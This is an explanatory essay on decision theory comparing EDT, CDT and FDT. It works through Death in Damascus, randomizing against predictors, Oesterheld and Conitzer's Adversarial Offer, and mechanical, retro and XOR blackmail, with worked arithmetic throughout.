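The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when *q* is about 0.99983, so randomizing gains the participant an average of eight cents over always taking one box.

The gain exists because the opaque box stays full if only one simulation takes both boxes. Let *e* be the small probability of taking both boxes. The real participant collects the visible $1,000 with probability *e*, but the opaque box is empty only if two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². When *e* is small enough, the expected gain of $1,000 × e exceeds the expected loss of $1,000,000 × 3e². The best *e* is about one in 6,000. If the large sum were only $10,000, the best *e* would be about 1.7% and the net expected gain a little over $8 (own derivation).

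With one simulation, the expected payoff is the same as under Aaronson's rule, and the participant should always take one box. As the number of simulations grows, a majority vote comes closer to the threshold rule. The best *q* then falls towards one half and the gain rises towards $500 (own derivation).

The participant reaches the same *q* while deliberating, even though she doesn't know which of the four she is. With probability 1/4 she is the real one, and taking one box costs her $1,000. With probability 3/4 she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The expected cost and benefit of taking one box are equal when *q* is about 0.99983. At a higher *q*, taking both boxes would look better, and at a lower one, taking one box would.

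EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes that a participant expects the others to use the same *q*, and that she learns nothing more about their choices from the result of her own random choice. He concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must always choose alike.

### Death in Damascus

A one-boxer profits from being predictable, but some predictors punish every predictable choice. In Gibbard and Harper's story, Death meets you in Damascus and tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and written down that city as the meeting place. You die if you are in the same city as Death and live if you are in the other.

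Suppose you value your life at $1,000,000 and Death's accuracy is 0.99. EDT gives each city an expected value of $10,000, because you will probably meet him wherever you go. FDT gives the same figures, since Death's prediction comes from a model of how you decide. CDT's figures depend on how likely you think you are to go to Aleppo (own arithmetic):

| Your probability of going | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | CDT's value for going | CDT's value for staying |
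|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| 80% | 0.794 | $206,000 | $794,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 0% | 0.01 | $990,000 | $10,000 |

Under CDT, your reason to stay grows as you become more confident that you will go to Aleppo, and your reason to go grows as you become more confident that you will stay. Neither act is ratifiable, meaning that neither is still best by CDT's standards once you are sure you will choose it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, where CDT favors it by the same margin however confident you are that you will choose it. Gibbard and Harper thought the instability came from the oddity of the story, not from a flaw in their theory.

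Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, describes the usual way to resolve an unstable decision. You begin with some probability for each act, neither 0 nor 1, and calculate each act's value under CDT. You then raise the probability of the better act a little. This changes your estimate of where Death is, so you calculate again, and you repeat this until the acts look equally good. Brian Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce applied it to unstable decisions. Isaac Levi objected that people can't coherently assign probabilities to acts they are still choosing between. Lu answers that you can at least suppose you have decided to stay, and see that going would then look better.

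In the simple story, deliberation settles at 50% for each city. Suppose the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, and let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Going is worth (1 − x) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, and staying is worth x × $1,000,000. These are equal when *x* is 0.4995, so deliberation settles when you think Death is 50.05% likely to be in Damascus and 49.95% likely to be in Aleppo. If Death is nearly always right, your probabilities of staying and going are also very close to 50.05% and 49.95% (own derivation).

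Accuracy therefore affects CDT's answer here, unlike in Newcomb's problem. At an accuracy of 0.51, deliberation settles when your probability of going is 47.5%. At 0.5005 or below, it settles on staying, because the most you could gain by outguessing Death is no more than the $1,000 the journey costs. EDT recommends staying at every accuracy, since you are equally likely to meet Death in either city and staying saves $1,000 (own derivation).

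Philosophers disagree about what you should do once deliberation has reached its balance. According to Lu, William Harper thinks you should choose randomly, with the probabilities your deliberation settled on. Harper describes such an agent as having "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Joyce allows this but also lets you pick either city by any arbitrary tie-breaker. You have an even chance of surviving if Death can't foresee your internal chance device, but still only a 1% chance if he can foresee your tie-breaker.

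### Foreseeing the act or only its probability

Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that some defenders of CDT overlook this difference. In one of his examples, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expected you not to open. Box A holds an extra $10, and you may open only one box.

Suppose first that the host can foresee only the probability with which you will open A. He puts the $100 in B if this probability is above 55% and in A if it is below. At exactly 55%, he chooses at random, putting the money in A 45% of the time. If you open A with 55% probability, each box has an expected value of $55, so you have no reason to change your mind. This is the only ratifiable choice, random or definite.

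If the host can foresee which box you will actually open, the same random choice never wins the $100. You get $10 when you open A and nothing when you open B, an average of $5.50. Yet after you make this random choice and update your beliefs, opening either box for certain appears to be worth $55. The random choice is therefore unratifiable, and so is every other choice.

Plommer thinks Arntzenius went wrong by valuing a random choice at the average of the acts it might select. Averaging works only if the device's result is independent of where the money is. He illustrates the mistake with two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A bet on Tim's species at even odds is fair. But if Tom is a cat, a friend makes you bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, the friend makes you bet that Tim is a cat. Each bet would be fair by itself, but under this arrangement you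 are certain to lose.

He thinks Death must be able to foresee where you will actually go, because otherwise you could always get an even chance by randomizing, which would defeat the point of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares allow intermediate cases, because they think an agent's own randomness weakens her link to a model of her much as the model's errors do. If her randomizing device is truly unpredictable, the model can reproduce her decision to use it but not the result.

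The same question arises without a predictor. In a case devised by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Their deaths are worth 10 units to him if he survives, his own death is worth −100, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. He is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses it and 5% likely if he doesn't. If Paul deliberates as Arntzenius describes, he settles on pressing it with a probability of 1/22, at which point pressing and not pressing both appear to be worth 0. But Plommer calculates that this random choice is actually worth about −4.3, because if Paul does end up pressing the button, he is probably a psychopath.

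One might object that a coin toss can't depend on Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that if it can't, pressing the button because of a coin toss is no longer evidence that Paul is a psychopath, which contradicts the description of the case. Anyone describing a case like this has to specify whether randomizing breaks the correlation. If it does, the probabilities given for ordinary choices don't apply to random ones.

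### Paying for a coin

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant in Damascus offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin that will decide which city you go to. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. Wherever he is waiting, the coin gives you an even chance of surviving.

CDT never recommends paying for the coin. Death is in exactly one of the two cities, so CDT's values for going and staying always add up to $1,000,000, and at least one of them must be $500,000 or more. The coin is worth $500,000 minus the fee, so either going or staying always looks better, even if the fee is a cent. Ahmed considers this a decisive counterexample to CDT, since the coin would raise your chance of surviving from 1% to 50%.

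EDT does recommend paying if the price is right. Let L be the value of your life and *c* the merchant's fee. Going or staying without the coin is worth (1 − R) × L, and the coin is worth L/2 − c. You should buy the toss when:

c < (R − 1/2) × L

If you value your life at $1,000,000, you should pay at most $10,000 for the coin when Death's accuracy is 0.51, $100,000 when it is 0.6 and $490,000 when it is 0.99. FDT sets the same limit if Death's prediction comes from a model of you. A CDT agent would also pay up to this amount if she could bind herself to the coin before Death made his prediction, because her commitment would then affect where he went (own derivation).

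A coin can therefore help much more against Death than in most versions of Newcomb's problem. It guarantees an even chance of survival because Death can be in only one city, whereas Newcomb's predictor can leave the opaque box empty if he expects you to use a coin. If a more vindictive Death foresaw that you would use a coin, he could do something similar by sending an assassin to the other city, and the coin would be worthless.

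### Lu's defence

In an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu defends CDT's refusal to pay. Lu first points out that you may not need the merchant. You could toss your own coin, or, as Harper suggests, your deliberation might work as an internal chance device. You would then have no reason to pay for randomness you could get for free. Neal similarly thinks that reasoning with CDT can sometimes lead inevitably to mental randomizing.

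If Death can foresee the free method's result with probability *r*, that method gives you a 1 − *r* chance of surviving, and the merchant's coin is worth up to (*r* − 1/2) × L more than the free method (own derivation). An ordinary coin might be as unpredictable as the merchant's, in which case you should keep your money. But Death could foresee a mental tie-breaker, such as adding up the digits of your phone number, by simulating your thoughts in detail. CDT recommends refusing the merchant's offer in both cases, so it gives the right answer in the first only by luck.

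Lu also questions whether Death could be so accurate if you had no way to randomize. When deliberation under CDT ends evenly balanced between the two cities, you can't tell which one you will go to. Death might rely on statistics about your past behaviour, but you have never faced this decision before. He might simulate your reasoning, but that would only show him the same balance. The paper concludes that perhaps no one could coherently believe she was facing this decision.

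This argument assumes that Death can't foresee what you can't foresee yourself. A person who breaks ties alphabetically, or by some habit she has never noticed, may seem unpredictable to herself, but someone who simulates the whole process could predict her choice. Lu's argument succeeds only if the final step is truly random, and people who truly randomize don't need the merchant.

The paper's last argument compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you carry a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first, the goalkeeper watches your muscles and face until you kick, so you should use the gadget to make his observations useless. In the second, he chooses a side as soon as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks you shouldn't use the gadget here, because the goalkeeper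 has already chosen. On this view, people want to pay the merchant because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

The comparison may instead persuade readers because it is hard to believe that a goalkeeper with closed eyes could save 99% of penalties, and a reader who doubts this will naturally think the gadget pointless. If he really does save 99% against kickers who don't use the gadget, they score once in a hundred kicks, while kickers who use it score half the time. An evidentialist will randomize in both cases. A reader who accepts the goalkeeper's record and still agrees with Lu already agrees with CDT. Lu admits that refusing the coin is highly counterintuitive and that CDT agents will do badly in the story, but blames this on a bizarre situation and the lack of a free way to randomize.

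### Buying a box that is probably empty

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer at least leaves with $1,000, and a causalist can say that she made the best of a bad situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case, called Adversarial Offer, in which a CDT agent could leave without losing anything but instead chooses to lose money to someone else.

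A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. If she predicted you would buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she predicted you would buy neither, both do. Her accuracy is 0.75, and she can predict the result of any random device you have.

If you buy a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is $0.75 and it costs $1, so you lose $0.25 on average. EDT therefore recommends buying neither box, and Oesterheld and Conitzer say that Levinstein and Soares's theory does too.

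CDT recommends buying one of the boxes. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your probabilities that the seller predicted you would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing money. That box costs $1 and holds $3 if it contains money, so CDT's value for buying it is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

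A CDT buyer changes her estimate as soon as she has paid, because she can then infer that her box is probably empty. If a hundred such buyers accept the offer, they will pay $100 and find about $75 (own example). The two boxes together held at least $3 every time, so there was always a box worth buying, but the buyers usually chose an empty one.

The seller can profit at any accuracy above 0.5, not just at 0.75, if she chooses a suitable prize. A CDT buyer always buys one of the boxes, so even a seller who guesses at random is right half the time. The prize must be more than $2 to tempt the buyer and less than $1/(1 − R), where R is the seller's accuracy, for her to gain on average. At an accuracy of 0.75, any prize between $2 and $4 works. At 0.51, the upper limit is about $2.04, so she could offer $2.02 and gain about a cent per sale. With the original $3 prizes, she would need an accuracy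 above two-thirds (own arithmetic, from Oesterheld and Conitzer's range).

A causalist might deny that anyone could predict her even this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people are somewhat predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Such programs learn from a player's earlier moves, so their records are weaker evidence of how well someone could predict a single purchase. But a buyer might also be a deterministic program, which a seller with its source code could predict perfectly. It would seem odd to defend CDT by denying that such a program could follow it.

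Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, makes a related argument that uses entangled particles instead of a predictor. Measurements of these particles give correlated results even over long distances. He argues that a CDT agent who gives any credence to certain causal explanations of these correlations should bet against quantum mechanics in some games that people could play, whatever evidence she has gathered. The conclusion depends on those explanations and on how one applies CDT to them, so a causalist has more ways to resist this argument than one based on a simple offer of two boxes.

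### Paying to avoid the offer

A causalist may object that Adversarial Offer produces only an expected loss, and the dispute between EDT and CDT is partly about which expectations matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and the seller hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay.

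A CDT buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats that purchase like any other predictable event. He expects it to cost him $0.25, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. If the seller's accuracy were 0.9, he would pay up to $0.70 to avoid it (own arithmetic). Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if it guarantees a loss, and many use Dutch books to argue that a person's beliefs or choices are irrational.

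An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the problem comes from Tuesday's decision. They also explain that the seller can't simply wait until the agent has bought a box and then charge him to return it, because an agent who knew about this second offer might foresee returning the box and so not buy it.

Causalists already accept that a rational person may disagree with her earlier self. A CDT agent would pay to commit to one box before the prediction but take both afterwards, because by then she has lost her influence over the contents. An EDT agent changes her mind when she sees what is in the transparent boxes. But the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new before Tuesday. The only change is that his choice has moved from the future to the present, and it is hard to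 see why this should justify paying $0.20.

### When the seller also punishes randomizing

A buyer who let a fair coin choose between the boxes would have at least an even chance of finding $3, and would gain at least $0.50 on average. EDT recommends using the coin if it is available (own derivation). CDT never strictly prefers the coin, because under CDT its value is the average of the two boxes' values. A CDT agent may toss it when the boxes seem equally good, but may instead break the tie alphabetically, which would let the seller keep taking the agent's money.

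Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider how the seller could respond to buyers who randomize. She might leave both boxes empty when she expects a buyer to use a coin, which is Nozick's rule applied to her game. She has an obvious motive for the rule, whereas Nozick gave Newcomb's predictor none. The rule doesn't always make her money, because a CDT buyer might think that she expected him to randomize, conclude that both boxes were probably empty, and buy neither.

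A more reliable method is for the seller to watch the buyer and remove the money if he takes out a coin before choosing a box. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it. The buyer is left with the original choice, in which CDT recommends buying a box. In a more complicated version, the seller doesn't have to watch him. She still leaves the boxes empty if she expects him to randomize, but the more likely he thinks it is that she has left them empty for this reason, the larger she makes the possible prizes. At least one box then always seems worth more than $1 to him, but the one he buys is worth less than $1 on average.

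Some causalists accept only ratifiable choices, but this doesn't help without an unpredictable coin, because no choice is then ratifiable. If you are sure you will buy one box, the other box looks better. If you are sure you will buy neither, each box has at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so buying one looks better by at least $1.25 (own arithmetic). With the coin, the only ratifiable choice is to buy each box with a probability of one half, which makes money. A ratificationist can therefore avoid the loss if such a coin is always available.

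If the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone predicted to randomize, even deciding by coin flip is unratifiable, because once you are sure you will flip the coin, you expect both boxes to be empty and would prefer not to buy. The ratificationist could insist that you can also make it unpredictable whether you will randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb problems are possible.

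### Changing the theory to avoid the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its usual form, but consider ways to repair the theory. One is to have the agent follow the policy that CDT would have chosen before her first decision. On Monday, she would compare paying the $0.20 with refusing both offers and see that refusing is better. But this doesn't help if there is only one decision, because the seller has already filled the boxes and CDT would still choose a policy of buying one.

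The repair can also make an answer depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. In their example, you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans you on Friday, and you face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Judged from Thursday, the best policy is to take one box, because your policy could still affect the scan. Without the peppermint, your first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and you would take both boxes.

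Another repair lets the agent consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set least favourable to it. In one set, the first box is probably empty, and in another, the second box is. Buying either box looks bad under one of the sets, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better under every set.

This version of CDT can give the same maximum price for the merchant's coin as EDT. Suppose the agent considers two sets of probabilities, the one she would have if she were sure of going to Aleppo and the one she would have if she were sure of staying. Each city is worth (1 − R) × L under whichever set is less favourable to it, while the coin is worth L/2 minus the fee under both. She will therefore pay up to (R − 1/2) × L for the coin. The same method values each of the seller's boxes at −$0.25 when the seller's accuracy is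 0.75, as EDT does (own derivation).

So the predictor's accuracy matters in both cases, although the agent still evaluates acts by their effects. But a causalist who adopts this version must explain why an agent should keep two conflicting sets of probabilities when deliberation would lead her to one, and why she should then judge every act by the worse set.

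## Blackmail by a predictor who sometimes errs

A blackmailer who can predict people's responses can choose to threaten only those who will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call their version of this case mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter explaining the situation.

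The case simplifies the Counterfactual Blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). In that problem, a researcher obtains the source code of an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. The researcher threatens to release a virus unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The virus would crash the market and cost each side at least $150 million.

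EDT and CDT both recommend paying once the letter has arrived. The program is already running, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The victim's choice is no longer evidence about whether the blackmailer will make the threat, because the victim already knows that the threat was made. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows she can safely threaten followers of either theory.

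An FDT agent refuses to pay, for the same reason that she leaves the visible $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. She supposes that her decision procedure returns "refuse" when she receives the letter. A blackmailer who had modelled that procedure would not have started the program, so the agent would have lost nothing. If the procedure returned "pay" instead, she would get the letter and lose $1,000.

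Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a perfect predictor, who never sends the letter to anyone who would refuse to pay. Followers of FDT, which advises refusing, therefore lose nothing. A predictor who makes mistakes will sometimes blackmail someone who refuses to pay, and that person will lose $1,000,000.

### How many mistakes are too many

Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a person who would refuse. Ex ante, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000. If the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

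e < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.1%

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent refuses when *e* is 0.09%, because refusing then costs her $900 on average. They also say that she would pay if *e* were 0.011%, but this is a slip. Refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so by their own method she should still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100 (own arithmetic).

These figures assume that nobody who would pay escapes the threat. If the blackmailer threatens payers with probability *a*, demands a sum C and can do damage D, FDT recommends refusing when:

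e × D < a × C

If she overlooks one payer in ten, a policy of paying costs $900 on average, and the threshold for *e* falls to 0.09%. The two policies would then be equally good in Yudkowsky and Soares's first example. If she overlooks half the payers, the threshold falls to 0.05% (own derivation).

If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, *a* is R and *e* is 1 − R, and refusing is better when R is above D/(C + D). The table applies both thresholds to three cases. In the third, an example from Schwarz, a victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. The table counts ruin as a loss of $1,000,000 (own derivation).

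| Case | Demand | Damage | FDT refuses if *e* is below (all payers threatened) | FDT refuses if R is above (equal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| Schwarz's example | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

Refusing a small blackmail demand makes sense only if the predictor is far more accurate than it needs to be to justify one-boxing, because a refuser risks losing $1 million to save $1,000, while a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1 million. If both predictors are right 99% of the time, an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but pays the blackmailer, because refusing would cost her $10,000 on average and paying only $990 (own arithmetic).

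A blackmailer who made that many mistakes might not stay in business, since each refusal costs her $1,000,000 too. To profit, she must send more than a thousand letters to payers for each one she sends to a refuser. Whether she can depends on how many refusers there are. If half of her possible victims would refuse, and she threatens everyone who would pay, she profits only if *e* is below 0.1%, which is also exactly the range in which refusing is the better policy. If only 1% would refuse, she can profit with *e* as high as 9.9%, and a person in that population may do better by paying (own derivation).

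### Refusing once in a thousand

A victim who has an unpredictable random device can use it to decide whether to pay or refuse. Suppose she pays 999 times in 1,000 and refuses otherwise, and the blackmailer can foresee these odds but not the result. From a threat, the blackmailer can expect to gain 0.999 × $1,000 = $999 and lose 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, so leaving the victim alone is slightly better. Any chance of refusal above one in 1,001 deters the blackmailer (own derivation).

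A victim who always refuses also deters the blackmailer, but loses $1,000,000 if the blackmailer threatens her by mistake. If the victim refuses with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, a mistaken threat costs her 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,999 on average. The table compares several probabilities of refusal. Its last column gives the probability of a mistaken threat above which always paying is cheaper, assuming the blackmailer threatens everyone who always pays (own arithmetic).

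| Chance of refusing | Blackmailer's expected gain from a threat | Her expected loss | Average cost of a mistaken threat to the victim | Paying is cheaper if mistaken threats are likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $999 | $1,000 | $1,999 | 50% |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 | $10,990 | 9.1% |
| 10% | $900 | $100,000 | $100,900 | 0.99% |
| 100% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Mistaken threats are probably most common in the first row, where the blackmailer's expected loss exceeds her expected gain by only a dollar. She will make the threat if she underestimates the chance of refusal by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. With someone who refuses 1% of the time, she would have to underestimate it about tenfold. If she mistakenly threatens 30% of people who refuse once in 1,000, 1% of those who refuse once in 100, and 0.05% of those who always refuse, the three policies cost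 about $600, $110 and $500 on average, so refusing once in 100 costs the least (own example).

The calculation also assumes that the blackmailer cares about her average winnings. If she is very risk-averse, like Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, a smaller chance of refusal may be enough to deter her. If she acts only on the victim's most likely response, the victim has to refuse at least half the time.

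It also matters that the blackmailer can't foresee the result. If the victim uses a pseudorandom method that the blackmailer can work out, the blackmailer will make the threat whenever the method will select "pay". The victim then pays $1,000 999 times out of 1,000 and saves an average of one dollar (own arithmetic).

A small chance of refusal deters the blackmailer only because he would share the damage. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret and loses little by making the threat. If the threat costs him $1 and a refusal costs him nothing more, the victim has to refuse more than 99% of the time to make the threat unprofitable (own arithmetic).

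Finally, the victim must obey the device even when the result is "refuse". The letter has already arrived by then, so EDT and CDT recommend ignoring the device and paying. A blackmailer who knows that she follows either theory will therefore treat her as someone who always pays, unless something forces her to act on the result. FDT recommends obeying the device, even though refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying.

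### After the letter arrives

Schwarz considers it obvious that the victim in his example should pay the $1, because she has already received the threat and refusing now will only ruin her. FDT recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably never have received the threat.

A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that the situation is impossible, because a blackmailer who knew that someone followed FDT wouldn't threaten her. Schwarz replied that he meant an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer, so an FDT agent could still receive a threat. He also stipulated that the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. This rules out an ordinary reason for standing firm, which is to discourage future blackmailers.

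His objection applies only where FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, this requires the blackmailer to threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* discusses an example by the critic omnizoid that easily meets this kind of requirement. The blackmailer threatens one person a year, and the chance that this person would refuse is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Refusing is then an excellent policy ex ante, but a person who receives the mistaken threat still faces ruin if they refuse.

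Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They say an FDT agent refuses even if she knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses.

Suppose *e* is 0.05% and 10,000 people would refuse. On average, five of them receive the letter and lose $5,000,000 in total. If all 10,000 would pay, they lose $10,000,000 in total (own example). Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on this sort of average, but he doesn't think the average is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to compare how people do when they face the same choice, however they came to face it. By that test, each of the five who received the letter should have paid and would have been $999,000 better off.

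Another reply questions whether the person reading the letter has to be the real victim. A commenter quoted to Schwarz the argument that the story could equally describe a hypothetical version of you, whose refusal prevents the real threat. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Soares and Fallenstein claim only that the agent in their case acts *as if* it can't tell whether it is observing the virus or is just part of the blackmailer's prediction. An agent can act this way without doubting that it is real.

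If the blackmailer made the prediction by running a conscious simulation, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, the victim might be the simulation. That possibility doesn't settle what CDT recommends. A victim who expects to pay should think it equally likely that she is real or simulated, because both versions see a letter. Refusing costs the real person nothing if the victim is the simulation and $1,000,000 if she is real, an average of $500,000. Paying costs the real person $1,000 in either case, so CDT recommends paying.

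Suppose instead that the victim expects to refuse and the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. The real victim would then almost never see a letter, so a victim who sees one should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If she pays, the blackmailer will threaten a real person who will refuse and lose $1,000,000, so CDT recommends refusing. Both paying and refusing are therefore ratifiable, provided that the simulated victim cares about the real one as much as about herself (own derivation).

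### Committing in advance

The two sides agree much more about what to do before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT and CDT agents would both pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. If the blackmailer would threaten every payer, the commitment is worth $1,000 − *e* × $1,000,000, which is $1,000 with a perfect predictor and $500 when *e* is 0.05% (own derivation). The commitment has to take effect while it can still influence the prediction, as does a CDT agent's contract to take one box.

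*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* concludes that FDT agents' higher average winnings are a reason to make yourself someone who refuses blackmail in advance, but that it isn't clear they are a reason to refuse once someone is already blackmailing you.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which would study how we should bind our future selves to choices that may then be irrational. The essay recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, much as you might tell yourself in the evening that you will get up early. Someone who kept this commitment would refuse the blackmailer, and would take the box with the visible bomb in MacAskill's example. According to the essay, FDT recommends the same choices, but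 the commitment approach does not adopt FDT's claim that they are rational. The essay nevertheless argues that the approach ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions, and it leaves open whether people could keep the commitment when their lives were at stake.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar distinction about one-boxing. He has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. But a person who had used it would be carrying out a plan when the time came, rather than making a decision. In the blackmail case, this means that a rational person could refuse to pay without rationally deciding to do so when the letter arrives.

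His earlier suggestion, that a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride would resist blackmail, leaves her free to choose. In mechanical blackmail, though, her pride would have to make refusing worth more than $999,000 to her (own arithmetic). She would then refuse even a mistaken threat without regret, but she would no longer have the preferences that the original problem gives her.

Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to refuse without needing to bind itself first. They propose that it choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, and then follow that rule whatever it observes. A version of CDT that chooses policies this way refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail. But it still judges each policy by its causal effects, and Soares and Fallenstein devised a second case, Retro Blackmail, to show why this is a problem.

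In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the AI system's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the system will do so. A CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't affect a prediction based on a copy that someone else already holds. If it expects the researcher to predict payment, becoming a refuser would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser.

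They prefer a different argument, in which the agent recognises that the copy will reason as it does. If the agent decides to rewrite itself, the researcher will find that the copy would do the same, and will not release the virus. This argument relies on subjunctive dependence rather than causal effects, so a causalist who rejects that move in Newcomb's problem will reject it here too.

According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, people seldom face this difficulty because nobody has studied them closely enough to predict in advance whether they will commit themselves. A person who commits early can therefore get nearly all the protection from blackmail that FDT offers. A computer program may have no chance to commit before someone copies its code.

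## A letter that links a disaster to your response

In mechanical blackmail, the victim's payment at least stops the program that would harm her. In the termite letter, the payment stops nothing, and EDT recommends paying anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether she has termites, predicts how she would respond to a certain letter, and then decides whether to send it. In the letter, the predictor claims to know about the termites and to have written to her if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

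- The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The case is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. Yudkowsky has since objected that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

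The idea comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who called their version Evidential Blackmail. An AI system has invested in a company whose chief executive may have to resign over a scandal. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher has the system's source code and has found out whether there is a scandal. The researcher uses the same rule to decide whether to send the system a message asking for $100 million.

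Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor is infallible. There are four possible combinations of letter and termites, and the homeowner's response determines which two of them can occur:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter; she loses $1,000,000 | letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | letter; she loses $1,000,000 | no letter; she loses nothing |

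If you are someone who would pay, the letter comes when the house is sound instead of when it is infested, but termites are no less likely.

### Why EDT pays and the other theories refuse

Once the letter has arrived, either she pays and has no termites, or she refuses and has them. Paying is therefore evidence that she will lose only $1,000, and refusing is evidence that she will lose $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. A predictor who knows that she follows EDT can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites.

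In the original version, a system that followed EDT would get the message whenever there was no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so it would pay the researcher $99.6 million on average. The scandal would cost it only $0.6 million on average, and paying wouldn't reduce that (own arithmetic).

CDT uses the same probability of termites for both acts, because the homeowner can't affect whether she has them. Paying is therefore $1,000 worse than refusing, so she refuses.

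FDT also recommends refusing to pay. If her decision procedure returned "pay", the predictor would send the letter only when the house had no termites, but this wouldn't change whether the house had them. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusing (my calculation).

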